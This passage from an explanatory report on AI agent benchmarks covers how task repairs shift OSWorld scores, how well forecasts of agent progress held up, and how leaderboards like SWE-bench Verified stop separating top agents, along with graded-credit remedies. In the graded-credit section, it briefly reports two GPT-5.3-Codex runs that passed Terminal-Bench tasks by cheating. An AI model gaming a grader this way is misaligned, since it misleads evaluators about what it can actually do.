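The evidence allows only rough estimates of how changes in tasks and grading affect scores. Nobody has measured how training on the benchmark's tasks affected the scores of the record-setting systems.

| Benchmark | Rise in the best score | Change in the test | Likely contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, to December 2025 | 60 points | July repair and later edits | 0 to 11 points |
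| GAIA, to April 2026 | 78 points | Almost none | Close to 0 |
| WebArena, tasks that people attempted | 66 points | Verdicts checked by hand | 0 to 6 points |

The estimate for OSWorld starts from OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, which completes a third of the tasks. If the July repair had made another 10% of the tasks passable, the agent's score should have risen by about three points. It fell by 1.3 points. Given normal variation between runs, the repair could have made at most about another 10% of the tasks passable. A repair of that size would have raised the score of an agent that completes nearly three quarters of the tasks, as Agent S3 did in December 2025, by about seven points.

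About 36 instructions changed after July. If half of them had been impossible to satisfy before, correcting them would have given Agent S3 almost four more points. Half is a deliberately high assumption, since many of the edits probably just clarified tasks that agents could already pass.

GAIA's questions and grader have hardly changed. Some of the websites needed to answer the questions have presumably changed or disappeared, which would make the questions harder and the real gain larger than the scores show. Repeated submissions are more likely to have inflated the scores, but choosing the highest-scoring of several equally good versions of an agent would probably add no more than two or three points.

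The upper estimate for WebArena assumes that hand-checking raised the score of NEC's agent by about as much as it would have raised OpAgent's, which is ten tasks out of 179.

OSWorld's repairs matter more for the comparison with people. If the repairs had raised the students' score by as much as the highest estimate of Agent S3's gain, the students would have scored about 83%. Pointer Agent was the first verified agent to beat that, scoring 83.6% in May 2026, five months after Agent S3 passed the original human score.

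## How well forecasts of agent scores have done

Few forecasts of agent scores have been published, but most have been fairly accurate. The main forecasts for OSWorld were off by five months or less, and the one for GAIA was about right. Extending the trend of past scores also gives accurate dates for OSWorld, but it fails on WebArena. Whether a forecast came true can depend on which results count, especially when its target is the human baseline.

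### How to extend a trend

Extrapolating a score involves four steps:

1. Choose the data, meaning which scores to include and which dates to give them.
2. Choose a shape, such as a straight line, which eventually passes 100%, or an S-curve, which levels off.
3. Set a ceiling, the highest score an agent could get.
4. Extend the line and read off the date when it reaches the target.

On an S-curve with ceiling c, the quantity ln(p/(c − p)) rises by a constant amount r each month, where p is the score. The time from score p₁ to score p₂ is therefore

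months = [ln(p₂/(c − p₂)) − ln(p₁/(c − p₁))] ÷ r

With a ceiling of 100%, this quantity is the log-odds.

OSWorld's best score rose from 12.24% in April 2024 to 60.76% in August 2025. In log-odds, that is a rise from −1.97 to 0.44, or 0.15 a month. A line extended at that rate reaches the human score of 72.36% (log-odds 0.96) three and a half months later, in November 2025, and 90% in July 2026. The recorded dates for those two scores were 11 December 2025 and 25 July 2026.

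This fit uses two points from one benchmark, chosen after the outcome was known, so the match doesn't show that a forecaster could have relied on the method in August 2025.

The predicted date for reaching human level depends on which score is used as the latest. In October 2024, a forecaster using Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14.9% would have predicted September 2030. A month later, the best known score was 24.5%, from a scaffold called OSCAR running GPT-4o, and extending a line through that score gives June 2026. Using OpenAI's 32.6% from January 2025 gives January 2026.

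The shape and ceiling matter more for high targets. All the lines below use the scores from April 2024 and August 2025.

| Shape | Reaches 72.36% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | November 2025 | May 2026 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 95% | November 2025 | Around the end of October 2026 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 90% | December 2025 | Never |
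| Recorded date | 11 December 2025 | 25 July 2026 |

A ceiling of 90% would have seemed reasonable in 2025, since Epoch AI had found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. A forecast with that ceiling gives the most accurate date for reaching the human score but the least accurate date for reaching 90%. Two early scores aren't enough to determine which ceiling is right.

### The same method on WebArena

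WebArena's best score rose from 14.41% in July 2023 to Jace.AI's 57.1% in August 2024, a rate of 0.16 log-odds a month. This rate is slightly faster than OSWorld's, but the forecast based on it is far too optimistic. The table also includes a line that ends at SteP's 33.5% in April 2024.

| Scores used | Reaches 78.24% | February 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 and August 2024 | February 2025 | 78% | 94% |
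| July 2023 and April 2024 | August 2025 | 63% | 85% |
| Recorded on all 812 tasks | Not reached | 61.7% | 71.2% |

The first line fails because it ends at Jace.AI's score, an early outlier. The second line is almost exactly right for February 2025 but 14 points too high for December, because progress slowed during 2025. The scores up to August 2024 showed no sign of that slowdown. NEC's 75.7% may also date from 2025, which would reduce the December error to about 10 points.

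### Forecasts made in advance

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey with 421 respondents by AI Digest, a site that publishes explainers about AI. Among other things, the survey asked for the best OSWorld score by the end of 2025. The forecasting site Metaculus asked its users the same question in *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024), and so did Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money.

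The other forecasts come from a Hugging Face post that extends a plot of GAIA scores and from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of very rapid AI progress. There seems to be no comparable forecast for WebArena.

| Forecast | Date made | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | November 2024 to January 2025 | OSWorld score of 60% by the end of 2025 | 72.6% |
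| Manifold | 12 February 2025 | 58% chance of an OSWorld score of at least 70% by the end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| GAIA plot | Apparently March 2025 | Agents "headed to catch up with the human baseline in early 2026" | Reached by 16 April 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | 3 April 2025 | 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025 | 69.9% on 4 October 2025 |
| *AI 2027* | 3 April 2025 | 80% on OSWorld in early 2026 | 80.4% on 20 April 2026 |
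| Metaculus, median | June 2025 | OSWorld score of 72.3% by the end of 2025 | 72.6% |

The survey's median forecast was 12.6 points too low, and agents passed 60% almost five months before the deadline. Yet according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median was close to a simple extrapolation at the time. A log-odds line through 12.24% and 24.5% reaches about 58% at the end of 2025, but scores rose faster than that.

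Respondents disagreed about what made OSWorld hard. Those who forecast high scores thought the obstacles were mostly engineering problems that more staff time would fix. Those who forecast low scores pointed out that the tasks require vision, a weakness of language models. Epoch AI considers the vision argument overstated because agents can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface, though few people knew this then.

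Metaculus' median forecast was off by only 0.3 points, but it came from 11 people, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 62.9% to 82.3%. A later copy of the question shows a forecast of 71.9% from 12 people. The Metaculus forecasters also had several months more data than the survey's respondents. Manifold's early traders did not have that extra data and still put the chance of a score of 70% or more above 50%, though very little money was at stake.

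The GAIA forecast was probably right, since the first score above 92% most likely dates from early 2026. One of the two systems that reached 92% could date from as early as August 2025, in which case the forecast date was a few months too late. The post gives no range of uncertainty. A line through GAIA's scores from November 2023 and September 2024 reaches 92% only in November 2026, so the plot presumably relied on faster gains after September 2024. The post also predicted that models fine-tuned for agent work would speed up progress, but the systems that reached 92% instead combined general models in elaborate scaffolds.

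### Whether AI 2027 was on time

Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025, compared with 38% for OpenAI's Operator and 70% for "a typical skilled non-expert human". Yutori's copy of the leaderboard shows a best score of 60.8% in early August and nothing above 65% until 4 October. Agents passed 65% about one month later than forecast if "mid-2025" runs to the end of August, and three months later if it means the start of July.

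The second forecast, 80% in early 2026, was for a fictional general-purpose model called Agent-1. Holo3 reached that score three weeks after the end of March, but H Company had trained it specifically for computer use. The first general-purpose model with a verified score above 80% without coding tools was Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, in July.

Kokotajlo and colleagues call 80% "equivalent to a skilled but non-expert human", although they had put such a person's score at 70% in the earlier forecast. Agents met the verbal description before 2026, since Agent S3 had already outscored the students by then, but they reached 80% slightly later than forecast.

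*Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from October 2025, concludes that the *AI 2027* scenario's forecasts for August came true weeks rather than months late. A commenter objected that the scenario referred to the original OSWorld, while the new scores came from the repaired version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 28% on the original tasks and 35.8% on the repaired ones. The commenter estimated that the best agent would score about 55.6% on the original, well short of the forecast 65%.

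The post's author replied that Operator's score had instead fallen from 38% to 31%, and the commenter withdrew the claim that progress was obviously slower than forecast. Neither pair of scores isolates the effect of the repair, because Operator's 38% came from runs of up to 200 steps and the Claude runs may have used different scaffolds. When both Operator runs had a limit of 50 steps, its score fell by only 1.3 points. If the repair alone caused Claude's rise, it helped some agents much more than Operator's result suggests.

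*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also produced the AI 2027 scenario, puts overall progress on the scenario's numerical forecasts at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Its text doesn't discuss OSWorld, where progress was faster than that on most readings. Counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, agents took six months to pass a score of 65% on OSWorld, against a predicted five (to the end of August), and 12.6 months to pass 80%, against a predicted 12. These times correspond to 83% and 95% of the predicted pace. If the scenario's "mid-2025" is read as 1 July instead of the end of August, the first figure falls to about 50%.

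In the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027*, one of the AI-2027 scenario's authors says that it was faster than their own median expectation. Progress slightly behind the scenario is therefore compatible with its authors having judged the pace well.

### Who expected too little and who expected too much

Experts have often underestimated benchmark progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the results of a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

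The example is weaker than it looks because the hard set has only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the post. A score of 33% would then mean five solved problems, and each problem would change the score by almost 7 points. But in a September 2025 paper, the institute reports the same error on three other tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuaLITY (reading comprehension). Subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) both predicted scores that were too low.

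Forecasters may underestimate scores partly because they don't extend the trend. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, AI Digest's respondents predicted a best score of 62%, but the actual best was 82%. Epoch AI read their explanations and found that many had reasoned from how hard the benchmark seemed instead of from past scores. Some also expected developers to withhold high scores because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny.

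A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), shows a similar pattern. Experts forecast the longest 80% time horizon on software tasks, which is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The median expert expected it to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. If horizons kept doubling every four months, the longest would be over six hours by then.

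Other forecasts were too high, most clearly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The median respondent to AI Digest's survey predicted 88% by the end of 2025, but the best score was 80.9%. *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Some survey respondents had expected scores to reach the benchmark's ceiling because developers were so focused on it.

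Epoch AI's review describes a similar mistake on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Its writer had expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of 2025, but the result was 40.7%. He thinks he read too much into one model, OpenAI's o3, which had raised the record from 2% to about 25% within a month of the benchmark's release. A WebArena forecast based on Jace.AI's score would have been wrong for the same reason.

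Expert forecasts of agent scores tend to be too low when forecasters ignore a trend and too high when they extrapolate from a sudden jump.

### Is the human baseline a useful target?

Forecasting when agents will reach a human baseline is useful because the question has a definite answer. The forecast "agents will score above 72.36% on OSWorld by the end of 2025" can turn out false, unlike "agents will soon be good at using computers". AI Futures Project values such forecasts because people can check them later and adjust their expectations of future progress.

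Critics reply that the answer is less definite than it seems, partly because OSWorld's tasks keep changing, as Epoch AI warns. Commenting on Manifold's question, Josh You argued that scores on the repaired version of OSWorld shouldn't count. Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, at first agreed and planned to estimate a score for the original tasks or void the question, but the repaired version counted in the end.

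OSWorld's result for 2025 supports the critics. AI Digest first recorded the year's best score as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. The human score lies between the two, so the correction changed the answer to whether agents had passed the human score from no to yes, although no agent had improved. It also changed the winning band on Manifold, which paid out on 70–80%. One trader there had thought the question was about models instead of complete systems, and another hadn't noticed that the leaderboard shows only single models by default.

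| Which results count | Best OSWorld score at the end of 2025 | Above the human score? |
|---|---|---|
| Any published claim | 76.3% | Yes |
| Verified results | 72.6% | Yes, by 0.24 points |
| Verified results with one attempt per task | 67.1% | No |
| Verified results from a single model | 62.9% | No |

Manifold's question had careful rules, but they didn't settle which systems should count. They excluded systems that let the grader pick the best of several attempts, because the students had no such help. Agent S3 qualifies under that rule because its own judge model chose among ten attempts without seeing the grader's results.

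Under another rule, an agent's computing could not cost more than a person's wages for the same task. Ten attempts with GPT-5 cost more than $7 per task, and the median task took a student about two minutes, so the student would have to earn over $200 an hour to match that. The gap is smaller on average because some tasks took people much longer, but a strict reading of the rule would probably have excluded Agent S3 and left a best score below 70%.

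The choice of rule matters more when a forecast needs to be precise. Agents reached the human score on OSWorld between October 2025 and April 2026, depending on the rule. If someone had asked in 2024 whether this would happen before 2030, the answer would be yes under every rule, but the answer for December 2025 would depend on the rule used.

The dates are close together only because scores were rising fast. On WebArena, scores rose slowly near the human score. NEC's agent passed the students there in August 2025, if a result on a subset of the tasks with hand-checked verdicts counts, but no agent has passed them yet on the full benchmark.

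Predicting the score itself is more robust. AI Digest's correction doubled the error of the survey's median, from 6.3 to 12.6 points, but the forecast was too low either way. A forecasting question still has to specify the version of the benchmark, the leaderboard and the number of attempts. It also has to allow for every outcome. Manifold's *When in 2026 will OS-World Verified be saturated by AI models?* lets traders choose only the quarter of 2026 in which an agent will reach 95%, with no option for a later date. Traders gave the first three quarters a combined probability of 80%, but the best verified score in early August was 90.2%. The log-odds line from August 2025 reaches 95% in late December 2026.

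## When a benchmark stops separating the best agents

A benchmark can stop separating the best agents well below a score of 95%, the level that Manifold's question about OSWorld-Verified treats as saturation. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real programming problems, the ten best agents on the official leaderboard are statistically tied, although none solves more than about 80%. On OSWorld-Verified, two agents still have a clear lead over the rest of the top ten. Developers usually respond to a tie by building a harder benchmark. For some kinds of task, grading the same work more finely would also separate the agents again.

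### Human level, the highest attainable score and a tie at the top

People may call a benchmark "solved" when an agent reaches the human baseline, when an agent reaches the highest attainable score, or when the best agents score so close together that chance could explain their order. One of these can happen without the others. In the table, a tier is a group of agents whose scores on a benchmark are statistically indistinguishable.

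| Benchmark | Human baseline | Highest attainable score | Order at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Passed in December 2025 | Perhaps close, since the best agent scores 90.2% | Two tiers in the top ten |
| GAIA, private questions | Reached by April 2026 | Unknown | First and second place are three questions apart |
| SWE-bench Verified | No human test | Not reached, since the top ten together solve about 90% and the best agent 79% | One tier in the top ten |

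Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, leave human baselines out of their definition of saturation. Baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and a benchmark can still rank systems that have all passed the human score. They call a benchmark saturated if two conditions hold:

1. The top systems are statistically indistinguishable.
2. Their scores are close to the highest level observed on the benchmark.

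If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated. A new kind of model may then pull ahead and make the benchmark useful again.

It can be hard to tell whether tied models could still improve or have reached the highest attainable score. On LiveBench, a set of regularly renewed questions, the top five models scored within about one point of each other, at around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues consider this stagnation, because the models still got a fifth of the test wrong. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, finds that the leaders on writing benchmarks are also mostly tied well below the maximum score. He argues that this is because the right answer depends partly on the reader's taste, which no model can know. If so, those models may already be at the highest attainable score, and the tie would be permanent.

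If a benchmark tests an ability well, tied scores near the maximum may mean that the best systems have mastered that ability. But scores can also be tied because the test is too small or too crude to detect a difference between the systems.

### The saturation index, step by step

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index between 0 and 1. For a benchmark with n tasks, it compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, both written as fractions:

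1. Estimate the error of each score: SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) ÷ n^0.5)
2. Combine the two errors: SE(gap) = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)
3. Divide the gap by its error: R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE(gap)
4. Convert the result to the index: S = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth systems have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. If the gap between their scores is twice its error, S falls to 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low if S is under 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9 and very high above that.

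The ordinary formula for the error of a score divides by n, the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the ordinary formula, the largest benchmarks would almost always look unsaturated, since even a tiny gap between scores would be many times its error.

In August 2026, the top five scores in Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard were 90.2, 86.0, 83.6, 83.4 and 82.8%. Leaving out tasks that need Google Drive, the benchmark has 361 tasks, so the effective size is √361 = 19. The combined error of the first and fifth scores is √((0.902 × 0.098 + 0.828 × 0.172) ÷ 19) = 0.110, or 11.0 points. The gap between them is 7.4 points, so R is 0.67 and S is 0.64, or moderate saturation.

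That result depends heavily on the exponent:

| Exponent of n | Effective size | Error of the gap | R | S | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 48.0 points | 0.15 | 0.98 | Very high |
| 0.5 (the default) | 19 | 11.0 points | 0.67 | 0.64 | Moderate |
| 1 (every task counts) | 361 | 2.5 points | 2.93 | 0.0002 | Very low |

The same five scores can therefore make OSWorld-Verified look almost fully saturated or hardly saturated at all. Akhtar and colleagues found similar sensitivity in their own data. When they changed the exponent from 0.5 to 1, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 of 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same category. They note that most moved only to a neighbouring one.

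The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether two agents differ. At the default setting, the fifth agent on OSWorld-Verified would have to score below about 65% to differ significantly from a leader at 90.2% under the usual 95% test (R above 1.96). With 361 tasks, a much smaller gap should be enough. Using the ordinary error, Intelligence-Indeed Agent's 4.2-point lead over second place could be chance, but its 6.6-point lead over third place probably isn't.

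One unusual entry can also change the index a lot. Without one strong agent, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, the top five scores on OSWorld-Verified would run from 86.0% to 81.5%, and S would rise from 0.64 to 0.87, which would put the benchmark in the "high" category.

The formula also treats two agents as if they had attempted separate samples of tasks, although they attempted the same ones. It ignores variation between runs, and each of the five leading entries comes from a single run. It uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the highest attainable score, so the leader is at the ceiling by definition. The index can show that the top systems are tied, but not whether the benchmark is saturated or has merely stagnated.

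### Which benchmarks saturate

Of the 60 text benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 29 had high or very high saturation, with 14 of those rated very high. In a statistical model that considered several properties together, a benchmark's age and test set size predicted saturation most consistently.

Older benchmarks were modestly more likely to be saturated. About 43% of those released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but that trend alone was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually tune their models to a fixed test, though they cannot establish the cause from their data.

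The effect of test size on S comes partly from how S is calculated. A larger test has a smaller estimated error, which lowers S even if the scores stay the same. Larger tests can detect smaller differences, but the correlation between test size and S is weaker evidence for this than it appears.

The study found no reliable benefit from keeping test sets private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so it could easily have missed one. Secret answers make a test harder to memorise, but they don't stop the best agents from improving until they are nearly tied, as happened on GAIA's private questions.

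Using multiple-choice or open-ended questions also made no clear difference. Benchmarks written by experts were somewhat better at separating the best agents than others of a similar age.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to agents. The study excluded benchmarks that use images. It covered SWE-bench, τ-bench and two versions of Terminal-Bench, but not OSWorld, GAIA or WebArena. Test size probably matters at least as much for agents, because their benchmarks are small. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, has 89 tasks, and OSWorld 2.0 has 108.

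A benchmark's age may work differently for agents, because an agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as its model. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 problems across nine scaffolds. A new scaffold can therefore break a tie between agents even without a new model.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies the same test to CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The top five agents were statistically indistinguishable on both an updated version of the benchmark and a new set of tasks. But the paper uses the same exponent of 0.5, so a stricter test might have shown differences.

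### How SWE-bench Verified lost its ranking power

A better way to compare two agents is to look at the tasks that only one of them solved, since tasks that both solved or both failed don't help to rank them. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) applies this idea to the published results for every task on SWE-bench Verified.

The two leading agents each solved 396 of the 500 problems. All of the top ten agents solved 285 of the problems, and none of them solved another 51, so only the remaining 164 could separate any of the ten. For a typical pair of top agents, the stronger one solved 93.5% of the problems that the weaker one solved, compared with the 77.4% expected from their scores alone.

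Suppose two agents disagree on 54 problems, and the first solves 28 of these and the second 26. The first agent ranks higher, but a coin tossed 54 times would often produce a split this close to even. To show a real difference, its lead b − c would have to satisfy approximately

|b − c| ≥ 1.96 × √(b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of problems that only the first or only the second agent solved. With 54 disagreements, the lead has to be about 15 problems, or 3 percentage points. The typical gap between neighbours in the top 30 is one problem. Liu and colleagues found that none of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly, nor did any agents two to five places apart.

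Liu and colleagues could still divide the top 30 into three tiers, or two with a stricter correction for the number of comparisons. The scores can distinguish a strong group from a weaker one, but not first place from fifth.

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) compared three leaderboards in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*. They worked down each ranking from the top and started a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the current tier's leader. Their method limits the chance of any false split to about 5%.

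| Leaderboard | Tiers in the top ten | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | One | Results for every task |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | One | Results for every attempt |
| OSWorld-Verified | Two | Seven of the ten agents |

SWE-bench Verified separates its top agents less well than it used to. In September 2024, the top ten scores spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. They now span 3.6 points, and the largest gap between neighbours is 1.4. The test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points.

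The exact number of tiers is less certain. When Dong and colleagues drew new random samples from the SWE-bench tasks, the top ten agents split into two tiers 59% of the time. The OSWorld result omits three agents because they had no results for individual tasks.

### When grading errors are larger than the gaps

Faulty tests add to the uncertainty. In one SWE-bench problem, Django, a web framework, has to pass a database password to another program as text. The correct solution converts the password to text in case it is a number. The original test uses only a password that is already text, so 25 solutions that skipped the conversion passed.

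Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for such gaps systematically. They had AI models write plausible but wrong solutions that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the top 30 agents' previously passing solutions (2,184 of 11,041). The first-place agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth.

Dong and colleagues calculate that the stronger tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. The figure ranges from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents, a wider spread than chance would explain. Neighbouring agents on the leaderboard are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, so a small difference in how often they benefit from weak tests can reverse their order.

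The stronger tests don't produce a reliable ranking of neighbours either. They reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, but so did deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random, on average. They were more useful for finding the leading group, which shrank from 23 of the top 30 agents to five. (Dong and colleagues treat the stronger tests as correct, although tests written by AI models may reject some good solutions.)

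False fails, where a test rejects a correct solution, can have a similar effect. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly because many of the problems that models often fail have such tests. An agent that fails one of these problems may be as good as an agent that passes because it happened to write its solution the way the test expects.

### A verdict that is too coarse and stops at the reference

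Dong and colleagues give two reasons why pass/fail grading stops separating the best agents. The first is that each task produces only a pass or a fail, and a few hundred such results are too little information to separate agents whose success rates differ by a percentage point or less.

The second is that the grader gives no credit for doing better than the reference solution, the answer or level of performance that the benchmark uses as its standard. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, an agent has to speed up a slow database query. The grader times the new query, checks whether the time is below a limit, and discards the measurement, so a query that barely meets the limit gets the same mark as one that runs ten times faster.

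Eighteen of the benchmark's 89 tasks measure a quantity in this way. Dong and colleagues reran 13 of them with four models, three times each, and reported the measurements. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass/fail. On a task to speed up an investment calculation, all their attempts passed, but Opus 5 had a median speedup of 10.9 times, against 1.3 times for each of the others. Across the 13 tasks, 69% of passing attempts beat the reference solution.

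These differences were harder to turn into an overall ranking. The measurements separated four of the six pairs of models, while pass/fail separated three. The additional pair, Opus 5 and Gemini, no longer differed significantly when only passing attempts counted. With three attempts per task, the experiment gives stronger evidence that agents differ on particular tasks than that one agent is better overall.

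### How graded credit works

Graded credit gives an agent a higher mark for a better result. Dong and colleagues propose this formula for one task:

score = G × min(3, max(0, log(J ÷ J_base) ÷ log(J_ref ÷ J_base)))

G is 1 if the result is valid and 0 if it isn't. J is the measured quantity (such as speed), J_base is a weak starting level, and J_ref is the reference. An agent scores 0 if it only matches the starting level and 1 if it matches the reference.

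Suppose the reference solution runs twice as fast as the original program. Under pass/fail grading, an agent needs to match the reference to pass.

| Agent's result | Pass/fail | Graded credit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output, 8 times as fast | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, 1.4 times as fast | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct, 2 times as fast | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, 4 times as fast | 1 | 2 |
| Correct, 16 times as fast | 1 | 3 (4 before the limit) |

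The logarithm gives equal credit for each doubling, whatever the unit of measurement. Without it, a few tasks with very large gains would determine the ranking. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, 5% of the tasks supplied 79% of the total under a linear score, compared with 11% under the logarithmic one. The limit of 3 prevents any single task from counting too much, but the exact value is a convention.

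ALE-Bench is a good test of the idea because the goal of each contest is to find the best possible solution to an optimisation problem, and human contestants' scores are available. Dong and colleagues took existing runs by 145 models and scored them in different ways. When matching the median human counted as a pass, the ten best models formed a single tier, and five of them passed 39 of the 40 contests. With graded credit, the top ten formed three tiers, and the saturation index, in a version that compares models task by task, fell from 1.00 to 0.03.

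Partial credit stopped at the median human score, so the top ten agents ended up in a single tier. The information needed to separate them was therefore in the results above that score, which almost half of all runs exceeded.

They also tested whether a higher pass mark would work as well. To do this, they split 141 of the models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later.

| How a run earns credit | Tiers among the ten best earlier models | Tiers among the ten best later models | Earlier models with zero on every task |
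|---|---|---|---|
| Match the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Match the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Reach a mark tuned to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Partial credit up to the median human | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Graded credit with a limit of 3 | 2 | 3 | 0% |

A pass mark separates only agents that score near it. Requiring a contest-winning score separated some of the newest models, but nearly all the older ones got zero, so it couldn't measure progress between the two groups. Graded credit was the only method in the table that separated the best models in both groups. With 40 tasks, the exact number of tiers is uncertain, and the release dates of 63 of the 95 later models are estimates.

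### Where graded credit doesn't help

A benchmark can give graded credit only if its tasks have something to measure. None of the 30 OSWorld-Verified tasks that Dong and colleagues sampled had a quantity that the grader compared with a limit, though with such a small sample the true share could be up to about 10%. For example, if a user asks an agent to duplicate two slides, an agent that does so correctly can't produce a better result. Its time and cost could vary, but they measure efficiency, not the quality of the result. GAIA's questions have the same problem, since each has one short correct answer.

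Graded credit also adds little when pass/fail scoring still works. On MLE-bench, medals separated the top ten agents into four tiers, while graded credit separated them into three. On METR's tasks, fewer than 4% of runs beat the reference, so graded credit could add little information. It helped more on AlgoTune, a set of problems about speeding up numerical programs, where it found three tiers instead of two.

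An agent may also find a way to raise the measured quantity without doing useful work. In the Terminal-Bench experiment, two runs by GPT-5.3-Codex passed by cheating. Their unusual measurements made them stand out, but more careful cheating might go unnoticed. The validity check G therefore has to be at least as strict as it is under pass/fail grading.

The paper is a preprint from November 2026, and it seems that no one has independently replicated it yet. Its evidence that raising the pass mark shifts the problem without solving it comes mostly from one benchmark. The finding that top agents are tied has stronger support, because Liu and colleagues separately found the same for SWE-bench Verified.

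### Choosing between the remedies

Removing the tasks that every leading agent solves does not improve the ranking. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 SWE-bench problems that some of the top 20 agents solved and others didn't, the spread of scores among the top 30 grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. Still, none of the 29 pairs of neighbouring agents differed significantly, because the removed problems had never helped to separate them.

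Adding similar tasks works in principle but takes far too many. In the example with 28 wins against 26, the benchmark would have to be about 1.96² × 54 ÷ 2² = 52 times as large, or 26,000 problems. OSWorld's 369 tasks took about 1,800 hours to create. At that rate, 26,000 tasks would take 127,000 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work. Far fewer tasks would be needed if they were chosen to separate the agents better. With a split of 32 against 22, about 1,040 problems would be enough, but it is hard to find tasks on which one leading agent consistently beats another.

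A harder version, such as OSWorld 2.0, is the most useful remedy when agents are close to the highest attainable score, because it gives the best agents room to improve and can test abilities that the old tasks didn't require. But it doesn't guarantee a better ranking. With 108 tasks, two agents that complete about 30% would need to be roughly 12 points apart to differ significantly, if we treat their results as separate samples. A harder test doesn't necessarily have better graders either. Yu and colleagues found weak tests about as often in SWE-bench Pro as in SWE-bench Verified, even though the best agent solved only 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro.

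New versions also make progress harder to follow. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards (the documents that developers publish with a new model) from seven laboratories. Only a third of the agent results used the same benchmark, version, set of tasks and scaffold as the laboratory's previous flagship model. Saturation is one reason for the changes, and others include leaked answers.

Regularly replacing a benchmark's questions is better at preventing memorised answers than at separating the leading agents. LiveBench had a saturation index of 0.99 despite its new questions, and LiveCodeBench, a similar programming benchmark, had 0.77. If each new set of questions is the same size and difficulty as the last, agents of similar ability will still be tied.

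Graded credit takes the least work of these remedies when a program can be made faster or a design lighter, because it can use existing tasks. In the Terminal-Bench experiment, printing the measurement took only one or two extra lines of code per task. For desktop and web tasks, it is more practical to divide longer tasks into checkpoints, as OSWorld 2.0 does, although agents still can't score above full completion.

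Developers could keep scores on the old and new versions of a benchmark comparable by rerunning a few earlier agents on both. When Dong and colleagues treated two halves of ALE-Bench as an old version and a harder new one, rerunning three earlier agents linked the scores almost as accurately as rerunning every old model.

Leaderboards could also publish tiers instead of exact ranks, which would require no new tasks. A company choosing between agents in the same tier would have to test them on its own work. But Liu and colleagues estimate that a test with 100 tasks would reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more if the agents' results were independent. Comparing the agents task by task could reveal smaller differences.

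## What a human-level score leaves unmeasured

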